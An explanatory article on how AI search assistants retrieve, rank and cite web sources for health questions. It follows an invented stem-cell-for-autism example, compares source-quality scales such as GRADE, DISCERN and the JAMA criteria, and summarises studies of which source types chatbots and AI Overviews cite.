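# How AI search assistants weigh sources when answering health questions

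## What happens between a health question and a cited answer?

A search-grounded answer is one that a language model writes after retrieving web pages or documents, usually with links to them. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. Google shows search-grounded answers above its ordinary search results and calls them AI Overviews. Its AI Mode offers similar answers in a conversation, as do chatbots such as ChatGPT when they search the web before replying. In each case, software retrieves documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes the answer. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

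In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason, 22% for information about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Many of them ask on behalf of a child or a parent. OpenAI estimated that its US users sent over 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*, 2026).

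Figures for chatbot use leave out people who see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews appear on the results page unasked. They have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Agnoli, Barna and colleagues in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that readers may not realize a machine wrote the text.

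A high-stakes health question is one where a wrong or incomplete answer could delay care or lead to a harmful choice. Google has a wider category, "Your Money or Your Life", for searches where the quality of information is critical, and in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) it promises "an even higher bar" for the sources shown in those searches. Researchers have to classify questions one by one. Agnoli and colleagues took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They counted a question as high-risk if a poor answer might miss an emergency, or might oversimplify and omit something the person needs for a decision. They put questions with uncertain evidence in the medium-risk group. The grouping is the researchers' own, and such grouping is hard because the risk also depends on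 what the person asking is about to do.

### One question and three pages

Suppose a parent types "Can stem cells treat my child's autism?" and the AI search assistant finds three candidate pages for its answer, all invented for this example.

The first, "Stem Cell Treatment for Autism: Can It Help My Child?", is from a clinic promoting a therapy it sells. It has testimonials, a price list and a small-print disclosure at the bottom that the health regulator has not approved the treatment. The second is a thread on a parents' forum, where one mother writes that her son began to speak after the infusions and another writes that hers came home with a fever and no change. The third is the health regulator's page, "Consumer alert: unapproved regenerative medicine products". It mentions autism once, in a list of conditions for which clinics sell unapproved stem cell products, and further down it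 describes infections in patients who received them.

An AI search assistant answers a health question in a series of steps, and at several of them the software doesn't have to consider who published a source. The regulator's page therefore may not carry the most weight, even though most people would want it to.

### From the question to the passages

The system first determines whether to search and whether to show an answer. Google aims to show AI Overviews where they add something to ordinary results and where its systems have high confidence in the response, and it describes efforts to keep them off dangerous topics. The form of the query also matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, against 9.5% of the rest. Agnoli and colleagues got an overview 96.4% of the time when they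 ran the HealthBench questions in September 2026. So the parent who types a full question will very probably get a written answer.

Chatbots can answer without searching. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) summarizes earlier work by Strauss and colleagues, who found that chatbots produced many responses without fetching any pages, and others by drawing on many pages but citing few.

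**Rewriting the query.** If the system does search, it rarely uses the parent's words alone. The model writes several related searches and runs them at once. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. In Google's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the parent, the extra searches might be "stem cell therapy autism success rate", "stem cell therapy autism cost", "stem cells autism parent experiences" and "is stem cell therapy for autism approved".

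The wording of a search favors some sources before any software has rated them. "Success rate" and "cost" are words that sellers use, while "approved" is a regulator's word. A developer who cares about source quality can intervene at this stage, for instance by having the model always add a search for official guidance. The parent's own phrasing has a similar effect. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and a parent who asks why stem cells help autism biases the search by assuming that they do.

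**Retrieving candidates.** The system next compares each search with an index, a stored catalog of pages. Older methods count the words that query and page share, with more weight on rare words. Newer ones turn both texts into vectors, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and often score a page by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

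Here *q* is the query's vector and *d* is the document's. A score near 1 means the two point in almost the same direction. The formula has no term for the author, the evidence or the seller's financial interest. In a basic RAG system, only relevance counts at this step. The seller's title nearly repeats the question, and the forum thread is full of the words that worried parents use. The regulator's page is mostly about other conditions and legal categories, so it may score lowest of the three.

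A page can also be unavailable as a source for reasons unrelated to its content. To appear in Google's AI features, it must be in Google's index and eligible to show a snippet (a short extract), and its site must be included in those features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. Even an excellent hospital page can't appear in the parent's answer if it fails these conditions. There may also be few good pages to find. Google uses the term "data voids" for searches on which the web holds little high-quality information. An unproven therapy is a likely place for one because the clinics that sell it have much more reason to write about it than most hospitals do.

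**Ranking.** Source quality can enter most directly at this stage. A ranking system can combine relevance with signs of reliability, and several scales exist for rating health pages on criteria such as authorship and disclosure. The system may rank in one pass or add reranking, which sorts the retrieved documents a second time before the model reads them. Google says its AI features are built on the ranking and quality systems of ordinary Search. If those systems work as intended on the parent's question, the regulator's page moves above the clinic's. A small company that builds a health chatbot on plain vector search may have no such step, in which case the order from the previous stage stays the same.

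However, Google's ordinary ranking does not fully determine which sources an AI Overview uses, so the results below an overview are a poor guide to what went into it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same search. They infer that a mechanism distinct from Google's ranking algorithm selects the sources. Fan-out is a more modest explanation for at least part of the gap, since a page that ranks well for "stem cell therapy autism cost" may not rank well for what the parent typed.

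The model's input may contain only passages from web pages, not the full pages. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, quoted by Schwartz in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026), describes giving the model snippets from the ranked results as the basis for an overview.

Cutting a page into extracts can remove a claim's provenance, meaning who published it, when, on what evidence and with what interest. On a clinic's site, next to a price list, a careful reader discounts the sentence "Many children show gains in speech and eye contact within six months." As a separate passage in the model's input, it looks much like a finding. A developer can limit this problem by attaching the publisher's name, the date and the type of source to every passage. Extraction can also lose important information from the regulator's page.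 If the software selects the passage closest to the query, it will take the list that mentions autism and may omit the paragraph on infections.

### Writing the answer and attaching the links

Suppose the model now writes three sentences: "Stem cell therapy is not an approved treatment for autism. Some parents report improvements in their child's speech. Trials in children with autism have not shown a clear benefit."

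The first sentence came from the regulator's page, and the second came from the forum thread and the clinic's page. None of the three pages mentions a trial. The third sentence came from patterns the model learned in training, from text that included medical papers. A model is more likely to use documents placed in its input, but it can still draw on what it learned in training. It is hard to tell from outside which of the two a statement came from. The researcher Nelson Liu, whose team tested early products such as Bing Chat, told Stanford HAI that it was "not clear how often" the models relied on the retrieved pages and how often they generated their own content.

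Companies try to keep models close to the documents. Google reports that in training AI Mode it rewards statements that are more likely to be accurate and that the inputs support. An earlier Google post (2024) attributed most errors in AI Overviews to misread queries, misread nuances of language on web pages, or a shortage of good information, rather than to fabrication. Such errors can still mislead the parent, for example when a model mistakes a hopeful forum post for a report of results.

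Some systems have the model insert a citation as it writes each sentence, while others start from finished text and look for pages that match it. The tool described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* takes text of any origin and returns references that support it, along with a score for how well they do so. According to the documentation Schwartz quotes, in AI Overviews and AI Mode the model writes the response from the search results and then cites pages that support it, a step Google calls "corroboration".

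A citation therefore identifies a page that is supposed to support a sentence, but the sentence may not have come from that page. In the example, matching software searches for a page to cite for the sentence about trials and attaches the regulator's page because it is the closest in subject. The parent sees an official link next to a claim that the regulator never made.

Quality also matters when the system selects which links to display. According to the same Google documentation, its systems weigh relevance and quality signals from Search together with a clear layout and "a diverse set of helpful sources". Diversity can favor the forum thread. So can a change Google made in May 2026 to surface more first-hand perspectives from public discussions, reported in PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026). Those perspectives may be just what a parent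 wants for advice on living with a condition, but personal stories are weak evidence of whether a treatment works.

Of the 3,481 overviews that Agnoli and colleagues analyzed, 327 cited no sources. The share without sources was highest for high-risk questions, at 17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. Questions that produced uncited overviews were also longer, averaging 73.5 words against 40.5 for those with citations, so length may account for part of the difference.

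### Four things a citation can seem to promise

A reader who sees a link beside a sentence may assume that the source is good, that the page supports the statement (which researchers call grounding), that the statement is true, and that the answer as a whole includes everything the person needed. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong while the other three are right, as in the following variations on the parent's answer. In the first three rows, the rest of the answer contains everything the parent needs.

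| What fails | Sentence in the answer | Page cited | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | "The regulator has not approved stem cells for autism." | Treatment seller | The small print does contain this, and it is true, but the link leads the parent to a company that sells the treatment. |
| Grounding | "Trials in children with autism have not shown a clear benefit." | Regulator | The statement is true and the source is good, but the page does not mention trials. |
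| Truth | "Two patients developed serious infections." | Regulator | The page gives this number through a typing error. The regulator's case files list twelve. |
| Completeness | "The regulator has not approved stem cells for autism." | Regulator | Source, support and truth are all in order, but the answer stops there and leaves out the infections. |

Real answers fail in these ways too. Google's AI Overview responded to a parent's question about a child who had bumped their head with advice that included keeping the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues found no such instruction on any of the pages it cited. This is a failure of grounding, but judging whether the advice is good requires checking medical evidence.

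Studies support using separate terms for source quality, faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of how faithfully its claims reflected them, so better sources alone would not fix misreporting. Agnoli and colleagues had a model, GPT-4.1, grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Some of that shortfall is probably due to the format, because overviews averaged 283 words and the median question had twelve criteria to meet.

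Omissions are also the hardest failure for the parent to catch. The parent can open the link to see who published the page and whether the sentence is there. But a parent who finds "not approved" on the regulator's page and stops reading will have confirmed the citation without learning about the infections.

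## What makes one health source more reliable than another?

A parent who opens the regulator's link can see who published the page. That helps, but it isn't enough to decide whether to believe every statement there, and it's little help in judging the clinic or the forum. Doctors, librarians, companies and public bodies have built many scales for judging health information. Some rate the studies behind a claim, some the visible features of a page, and some the organization that runs the site, so a page can score well on one scale and badly on another.

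### The evidence behind a claim

An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how well they guard against error. Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, are near the top. Randomized trials come next. They assign treatment by chance, so the groups being compared start out alike. Observational studies rank lower because people who chose a treatment may differ in other ways from people who didn't. Expert opinions and reports on single patients are near the bottom.

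A testimonial on the clinic's page ranks lower still, since nobody has checked the child's diagnosis or what other help the child was getting. It also lacks a comparison with children who didn't have the infusions, and many three-year-olds gain words over six months as they grow older.

Ranking studies by type alone is too crude, because a careless trial can mislead more than a careful observational study. Over 100 organizations have therefore endorsed a more flexible method called GRADE, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* by Reed Siemieniuk and Gordon Guyatt. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, also uses GRADE, as Schünemann and Higgins explain in its handbook.

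Reviewers who use GRADE first define the patients, the alternatives and the outcomes that matter. They then give each outcome one of four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and observational evidence starts at low. Reviewers can take off one or two levels for each of these problems:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies.
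- **Imprecision:** results so uncertain that the right decision could go either way.
- **Inconsistency:** studies that disagree with one another.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question.
- **Publication bias:** signs that some results never appeared in print.

More rarely they raise the rating, for example when an effect is very large or grows with the dose.

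Suppose two trials of stem cell infusions measured speech in a total of 60 autistic children. The evidence starts at high certainty. The trials relied on reports from parents who knew which children had received cells, so the reviewers take off a level for risk of bias. They take off another because, with so few children, the result is compatible with either a useful gain or no gain. Certainty about speech is then low, meaning the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate. Certainty about serious infections could be very low, because a rare harm may not show up at all among 60 children.

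GRADE applies to the evidence on an outcome, so a web page has no GRADE rating of its own. Software can't simply calculate one either, because Siemieniuk and Guyatt stress that the method involves judgment and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. The most useful ratings for a search system are those that reviewers have already published, often in clinical guidelines, which are sets of recommendations that professional or public bodies issue after reviewing the evidence.

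### What a page shows about itself

Most health pages have no evidence rating, so other scales score features that a reader can see. Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio proposed the best-known set of criteria in a 1997 editorial in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. The JAMA criteria are authorship (who wrote the page, with what credentials), attribution (references for the content), currency (dates of posting and updating) and disclosure (who owns and funds the site, and any conflicts of interest). Researchers usually give a page one point for each criterion it meets.

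These checks are quick, and software can apply them to thousands of pages, but they don't test whether the content is true. A page that lists references gets the point for attribution even if the references don't support its claims.

The Health On the Net Foundation in Geneva ran HONcode, a certification scheme with eight principles, and a site that passed could display a seal. The principles overlapped with JAMA's but were stricter in requiring balanced evidence for claims about a treatment's benefits. A reviewer who enforced that rule would have had grounds to refuse the stem cell clinic. The foundation closed in 2022, so a seal still on display doesn't show whether the page meets the principles now.

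DISCERN, a 16-item questionnaire for assessing written information about treatments, covers the content in more depth. Each item is scored from 1 to 5. The first eight cover reliability, including clear sources, a date, balance and an acknowledgment of uncertainty. The next seven cover how each treatment works, its benefits, its risks, what happens without treatment, the effect on quality of life, the alternatives, and support for making the decision together with a doctor. The last is an overall rating.

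Whitman, Husnoo and colleagues (2026), in *Online information on bowel resection for Crohn's disease*, applied DISCERN to 27 web pages about removing part of the bowel. They found the pages through Google in late 2023, using search terms patients had suggested, and got the same results when they repeated the search in March 2025. The average score was 3.1 out of 5, and only one page scored 5. Low- and moderate-quality pages were less open about their sources, and they focused on benefits and neglected risks.

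The researchers had excluded social media, newspaper articles and advertisements by healthcare companies, so a parent searching without those filters would probably find a worse selection of sites. They also found incorrect data on four of the 27 sites. They had to check for this separately because a person can fill in the DISCERN questionnaire without knowing whether the medical statements are correct.

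### Judging the publisher

Rating a website once takes much less work than rating each of its pages. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news and information sites out of 100 on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. Researchers often use a simpler method and sort web addresses into groups such as government, hospital, commercial and social media. The ending of an address is a weaker sign of reliability. In the United States, only government bodies can use ".gov", but anyone, including a clinic, can register a ".org".

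A domain rating gives every page on a site the same score, so on a large forum, a careful discussion of hospital stays would rate the same as a thread recommending bleach. A respected newspaper can run a weak health column, which would share the newspaper's rating. Many small clinics have no rating, and a search system has to treat their sites as either bad or average.

In 2021 an expert group convened by the US National Academy of Medicine proposed three principles for judging organizations that provide health information, in *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*. Sources should be science-based, meaning consistent with the best evidence available at the time. They should be objective, which requires steps to limit the influence of money and other interests. They should also be transparent and accountable about their limitations, conflicts of interest and mistakes.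 YouTube sponsored the project, and its staff attended the first hour of the group's first session to explain company policy and answer questions. The experts received no payment.

The group suggested that platforms could use existing checks as a first filter, provisionally treating accredited hospitals and universities, established medical journals and government bodies as credible. But accreditation tests whether a hospital provides care properly, not whether its videos are accurate. The group therefore called credibility an indicator of good information, not a guarantee, and urged platforms to check content as well.

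Many people who commented on the project wanted a simple score, but the group refused because its criteria don't all carry equal weight. It also advised against labeling sources "credible" or "non-credible", preferring descriptions such as "Accredited Health Care Organization" that let viewers judge for themselves. It took no position on whether platforms should promote credible sources.

In July 2021, YouTube began putting panels under health videos in the United States to describe the organization behind each one. It also began grouping videos from qualifying sources in a separate shelf in the search results. The shelf affects what people see more than the panel does, because it changes the order of the results, while a panel only helps viewers who read it.

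The 2021 principles left out individuals and for-profit companies, so they don't cover the stem cell clinic or the mothers on the forum. The academy's experts said explicitly that this was not a judgment on either group's credibility. A second phase considered both groups, along with unaccredited nonprofits. Google and YouTube supported that phase too, according to the Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2022).

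### Google's instructions to its raters

Google pays people around the world to score search results and publishes the instructions they follow. Those instructions, the *General Guidelines* (2025), set higher standards for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which include health, finances, safety and the welfare of society. Topics fall on a spectrum. Advice on when to go to the emergency room clearly belongs in the category, while advice on how often to replace a toothbrush may not. Two tests are whether a careful person would look for an expert to avoid harm and whether most people would be content to ask a friend.

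Raters then consider four qualities, which Google abbreviates as E-E-A-T:

- **Experience:** whether the author has lived through what the page describes. Google (2022) added this one last.
- **Expertise:** whether the author has the necessary knowledge or skill.
- **Authoritativeness:** whether people regard the author or site as a place to go for this topic.
- **Trust:** whether the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

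In Google's guidelines for search quality raters, trust matters more than experience, expertise or authoritativeness. A page that isn't trustworthy gets a low rating however strong it is on the other three. Google's example is a financial scam, which is untrustworthy even if the scammer is experienced and expert at running scams.

Unlike the JAMA criteria, these instructions require raters to look beyond the page and research a site's reputation in independent sources. For health topics, raters should rely on what experts in the field think of the site. They should also be skeptical of a site's claims about itself when it has a conflict of interest. Health advice gets the "Lowest" rating if it contradicts well-established expert consensus and could cause serious harm, even if the publisher looks official. However, Google limits this research to what the task time allows, so a hurried rater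 might trust a new clinic that has a polished site but no press coverage.

Google uses the scores to measure how well its systems work and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results. It tells raters that no single rating can move a page up or down, and Tucker (2023), writing for Google, also says that ratings don't directly influence ranking. Google explains that raters often compare two sets of results for the same search, one of them from the current version of Google. Raters therefore influence ranking indirectly, through the changes that Google adopts or drops after such tests.

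The guidelines are still useful as a statement of Google's aims. In May 2026 Google's John Mueller repeated that they are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), which quotes him, adds that they do describe the pages Google wants to rank. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that the September 2025 edition includes examples for AI Overviews. None of this shows that Google's systems find such pages, either for ordinary results or for AI answers.

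### The three stem cell pages on each scale

Suppose the clinic has improved its page since the parent's first search. It now has a physician listed as the author, a date from last month and twelve references to medical journals. The regulator's alert has a date but no named author or references. A careful person might then rate the three pages roughly as follows.

| Scale | Clinic's page | Forum thread | Regulator's page |
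|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA criteria | 4 of 4, if the small print counts as disclosure | 1 of 4, for dated posts | 2 of 4, for its date and clear ownership |
| DISCERN | Low to middling: explains the treatment and its benefits, but not the risks or alternatives | Low: no sources, though it touches on daily life | Middling: good on risks, little on alternatives or quality of life |
| Domain rating | Often none | One score for every thread on the site | High |
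| Google's rater guidance | Lowest, if its promises contradict expert consensus and could cause serious harm | Depends on whether the posts share experience or give treatment advice | High |
| Academy's 2021 principles | Out of scope, as a for-profit company | Out of scope, as individuals | Provisionally credible, as a government body |

The treatment seller scores well above the regulator on the JAMA criteria. The seller can earn that score honestly, with a real physician, a correct date and twelve genuine articles. But if some of those articles describe experiments in mice and the others describe bone marrow transplants for leukemia, the evidence is extremely indirect in GRADE terms, because none of it comes from children with autism. A reader or a program that scores pages would have to open the articles to find that out.

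The standards also differ on disclosure. The JAMA criteria give the clinic credit for stating its interest. Google's guidance treats a clear conflict of interest as a possible reason for distrust, whether or not it is disclosed. The academy's principles require both disclosure and steps to reduce the interest's influence. On this point the JAMA criteria are the least useful to the parent, since a company that discloses that it profits from a treatment still has a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

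DISCERN has the opposite problem with the regulator's page, because the questionnaire is designed for information that helps people choose among treatments, and the page is an alert about unapproved products. The page loses points for omitting speech therapy and other kinds of support, although a parent would still need another source for those. A low DISCERN score can mean that a page is bad, or only that it has a different purpose.

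### The best source depends on the claim

A search system that gives each page a single quality score has to average over all of this. It makes more sense for the parent to evaluate each claim separately.

The regulator is the best source on whether it has approved stem cells for autism, and the clinic is the best source on what its infusions cost. Neither is a good source on whether the infusions improve speech, because the clinic has an interest in the answer and a lack of approval doesn't show whether they work. To find out, the parent needs a systematic review or, failing that, a well-run trial, and none of the three pages is a review or a trial of that kind.

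The forum may be the best source on what infusion day is like for a frightened four-year-old. Google's guidelines similarly describe a sincere forum discussion about coping with liver cancer treatment as valuable experience, but call for expert sources on treatment options and life expectancy. Google also accepts usernames in place of real names on forums, whereas a username would not count as an author under the JAMA criteria.

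There is a good case for including patients' accounts, partly because medical pages often leave out what patients most want to know. In the Crohn's disease review, Whitman and colleagues scored 26 of the 27 pages 3 or less for describing how treatment affects quality of life. The exception was a page by a patient charity, Crohn's & Colitis UK. Patients can also notice harms that trials were too small or too short to detect, which is why drug regulators in the United States and Britain accept side-effect reports directly from the public. Even a formal recommendation can depend on what patients value. Under GRADE, a weak recommendation means that well-informed people are likely to make different choices, depending on what matters to them.

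Forums are less reliable for treatment advice because they can't show what would have happened without the treatment. People with a notable experience to report are also more likely to post. Suppose 100 children have infusions that do nothing, and 20 of them would have begun to speak more in those months anyway. Half of those 20 families post about it, but only one in ten of the other 80 do. The thread then holds 10 reports of success and 8 of no change. Most parents who posted saw an improvement, so a summary to that effect would be accurate even though the infusions did nothing. Some posts may also come from the clinic, and readers can't easily tell which ones.

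The mother who wrote that her son came home with a fever has told other parents something useful. If her account is honest, it shows that a fever can follow an infusion, but not how often that happens or whether the infusion caused this one. The same limits apply to the post by the mother whose son began to speak. A parent can easily act on the first post by asking a doctor about fever, but acting on the second means paying for an unapproved treatment and exposing a child to its risks.

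Google's guidelines allow high marks for first-hand experience on health topics only if the account is safe, trustworthy and consistent with expert consensus. That rules out a forum post recommending aspirin for chest pain so that a smoker can keep smoking, which Google rates "Lowest". Applied strictly, the condition could also rule out the first patient reports of a side effect that experts don't yet recognize. A better rule for an AI search assistant would be to use such posts to describe what people experienced, say how few posts there are, and never cite them as evidence that a treatment works.

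## Which sources do AI assistants cite for health questions?

Several research teams have asked AI assistants health questions and counted the links to each type of source. For everyday questions about symptoms and diagnosis, most links go to hospitals, public bodies, journals, charities and large commercial health sites. For questions about treatments that companies sell, some assistants link heavily to the sellers.

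### Questions about treatments for sale

Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and his colleagues asked six chatbots questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" and "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. Their 540 queries produced 5,025 links, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). Of these links, 49.1% led to research institutions and 23.4% to for-profit businesses selling treatments, about six times the 3.7% that led to governments and other public institutions.

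The share of links that led to sellers varied widely among the chatbots. It was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. All six had the same web to draw on, so the differences probably come from how each product searches and selects pages. A low share of links to sellers doesn't guarantee good evidence, because a university's experiment in mice may count as a research source just as a systematic review does.

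Some of the sellers didn't offer stem cells. Of the for-profit links, 17.3% (about 200) led to clinics offering applied behavior analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. If so, a business can get cited on a medical subject outside its field by writing a page that matches the question. Some of the clinics' pages may be accurate, since a clinic that sells one therapy has a motive to warn parents about another.

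Dietary supplements raise a similar problem. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft Copilot's answers about them. The tests are old. The researchers ran them in Japanese between July and September 2023, when Copilot was still called Bing Chat. They asked each of its three response modes at the time whether each of 30 popular supplements was effective against each of six conditions.

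The 540 answers contained 3,081 links. Blogs and other unregulated medical sites received 61.4% of them, and the researchers classed 72.7% of all links as leading to "unverified" sources. Their categories are debatable. The researchers counted supplement manufacturers' own websites, which received 7.8% of the links, as "verified". Moving those to the other group would raise the unverified share to just over 80%. But the unverified group also includes links to Bing's own search pages, which aren't really sources.

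Many of Copilot's answers were wrong. Two physicians reviewed the evidence and judged only three of the 180 pairings of supplement and condition effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Copilot called the supplement effective in 29% to 48% of its answers, depending on the mode, and its answers matched the physicians' judgments only about a third of the time.

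The results by condition don't clearly show that citing blogs made the answers less accurate. Constipation questions had the largest share of links to unregulated sites and the least accurate answers. Obesity questions had nearly as large a share, but Copilot did about as badly on blood pressure questions as on obesity questions, even though it used such sites less for blood pressure. Microsoft has since merged the three modes, so these figures are better read as an early warning about supplement questions than as a description of Copilot today.

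### Everyday questions

The results are better for the kinds of questions people commonly type into a search engine. On January 11, 2026, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 of these questions, requesting links each time (*Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, 2026). Of the 615 sources they analyzed, 30.6% were medical institutions, 19.3% were government resources, 12.4% were commercial health sites, and 11.9% were websites of professional practices.

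The researchers concluded that 75.7% of the sources were "established institutional" ones, including Wikipedia, the most cited organization at 10.7%, and a few news sites. Without Wikipedia and the news sites, the share falls to about 64%.

Many of the cited pages would do poorly on the JAMA criteria, since nearly 65% named no author and about 61% listed no references. A statement that a medical professional had reviewed the page appeared on 71.1% of the commercial pages but only 13.4% of the government ones. A search system that rewarded such statements would favor companies over public bodies, much as the JAMA criteria favored the stem cell clinic over the regulator.

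The best evidence comparing products concerns mental health. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity (an AI search engine) and Google's AI Overviews between June 25 and July 20, 2026. They asked 20 questions in English, such as "How is PTSD diagnosed?", five times each with and without the added request "List your Sources." The table gives the percentage of each product's links that led to each type of source.

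| Type of source | ChatGPT | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | 26.4 | 14.2 | 20.9 |
| Academic and journals | 22.3 | 18.0 | 24.3 |
| Nonprofit hospitals and health systems | 9.1 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Commercial health | 22.7 | 25.7 | 18.0 |
| Charities, professional and advocacy groups | 10.0 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Wikipedia and similar | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Social media, forums and video | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
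| News and other | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Commercial sites were the largest group only for AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that AI Overviews cite more commercial health publishers than Google's ordinary results do. In the mental health study, however, "commercial" covers both publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and sellers of treatment, such as drug companies, online therapy services and private clinics.

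A few answers on medications and treatment guidelines have a large influence on the percentages in the ChatGPT column. They had so many links that they raised ChatGPT's average to 32 per answer, although its typical answer had about as many links as those of the other assistants.

The sources cited depended considerably on the type of question. Academic sources received 56.9% of the links for questions about whether a treatment works, while charities and similar groups received 41.6% for questions about help in a crisis. As with stem cells, commercial sites were cited most where there was something to sell. Their largest share was 33.7%, for questions about medications, mainly through sites such as drugs.com and GoodRx.

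Asking for sources, as people are often advised to do, changed the share of each type of source by no more than about two percentage points. Choosing a different mode of the same chatbot may have a larger effect. For *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026), Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy put six questions about common operations and surgical conditions to nine chatbots and chatbot modes on August 20, 2025. They collected 1,249 references and rated the quality of each from 1 to 5.

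OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 received both the worst and the best average scores. Its ordinary mode scored 2.39, and its "Think" mode, which reasons for longer before answering, scored 4.49. Health portals, news sites and blogs supplied 54% of the ordinary mode's references, while journal articles supplied 47% of the Think mode's. The ordinary mode gave references only when the researchers asked for them. The study used just six questions, and the three researchers did the rating themselves, but their ratings agreed closely and the gap between the two modes is large.

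Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Health and wellness websites were the main sources for both AI Overviews and featured snippets (short extracts from a web page that Google displays prominently in its results), though snippets often linked to commercial sites as well. When both features appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases, so a parent can get conflicting information even when both draw on the same type of site. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets included medical safeguards.

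### A product and its model can cite different sources

Researchers often test a model through an API, an interface that lets a program send it questions. This is quicker than copying links by hand from a website, but the results can be quite different from what the public sees.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their questions through the APIs of the same three companies in July 2026. Across the English questions, the commercial share fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The contrast was greatest for OpenAI, whose gpt-5.4-mini model cited no commercial health sites in English, while 70.6% of its links went to government sources. It used 21 websites for all the English questions, compared with 641 for ChatGPT.

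The companies don't disclose which models run their free products, so part of the difference may come from comparing different models. Still, an API test may not reflect the links a parent will see in ChatGPT. Likewise, a company that picks a model based on its behavior in ChatGPT may get different behavior when it builds its own health service on the API.

### YouTube, and who is on it

For *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), Zha and Chang collected 1,920 responses to health searches across 12 countries in May 2026. They used Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, for China and Google for the other 11 countries. They ran the ten most popular searches on each of 12 topics, including diabetes, depression, abortion and acupuncture.

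In the United States, Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube more often than any other website, including those of the Mayo Clinic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the World Health Organization. YouTube also ranked first in many other countries. In the mental health study, it led the social media and video category but received only 7.7% of the overviews' links.

Zha and Chang listed the 11 YouTube channels that overviews cited most for searches in English. Six belong to hospitals or health systems, led by Mass General Brigham with 53 citations and Temple Health with 48. Those six received 229 of the list's 343 citations, or about two-thirds. The list also includes GoodRx, a channel called Doctor O'Donovan, and The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel with no health credentials.

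These are only the most cited channels. The less cited ones could be better or worse on average, and a count that records only "youtube.com" can't show which. YouTube's panels about the organizations behind health videos could provide some of the missing information.

Zha and Chang interpret YouTube's ranking as a sign that Google, whose parent company owns YouTube, sends users to its own platform. Baidu's overviews also often cited several Baidu services, although their most cited site, the medical platform Bohe, is independent. YouTube's ranking is weak evidence of favoritism, because videos from every hospital on YouTube count toward one total, while each hospital's own website is counted separately. A stronger test would compare how often YouTube appears in the overview and in the ordinary results for the same search.

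Google promises to hold health sources to a higher standard and prefers a diverse set of links, but these aims don't settle the matter either. A hospital's video satisfies both, but it's hard to see how an amateur's video meets a higher standard for medical advice, even though it adds diversity.

### Reddit and other forums

The common claim that AI search relies on Reddit rests largely on figures for all topics combined. These figures can't be applied to health, because people also search for restaurants, phones and video games. The marketing firm Profound analyzed 30 million citations from August 2024 to June 2025 and put Reddit at 21% for AI Overviews and 46.7% for Perplexity, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (2025).

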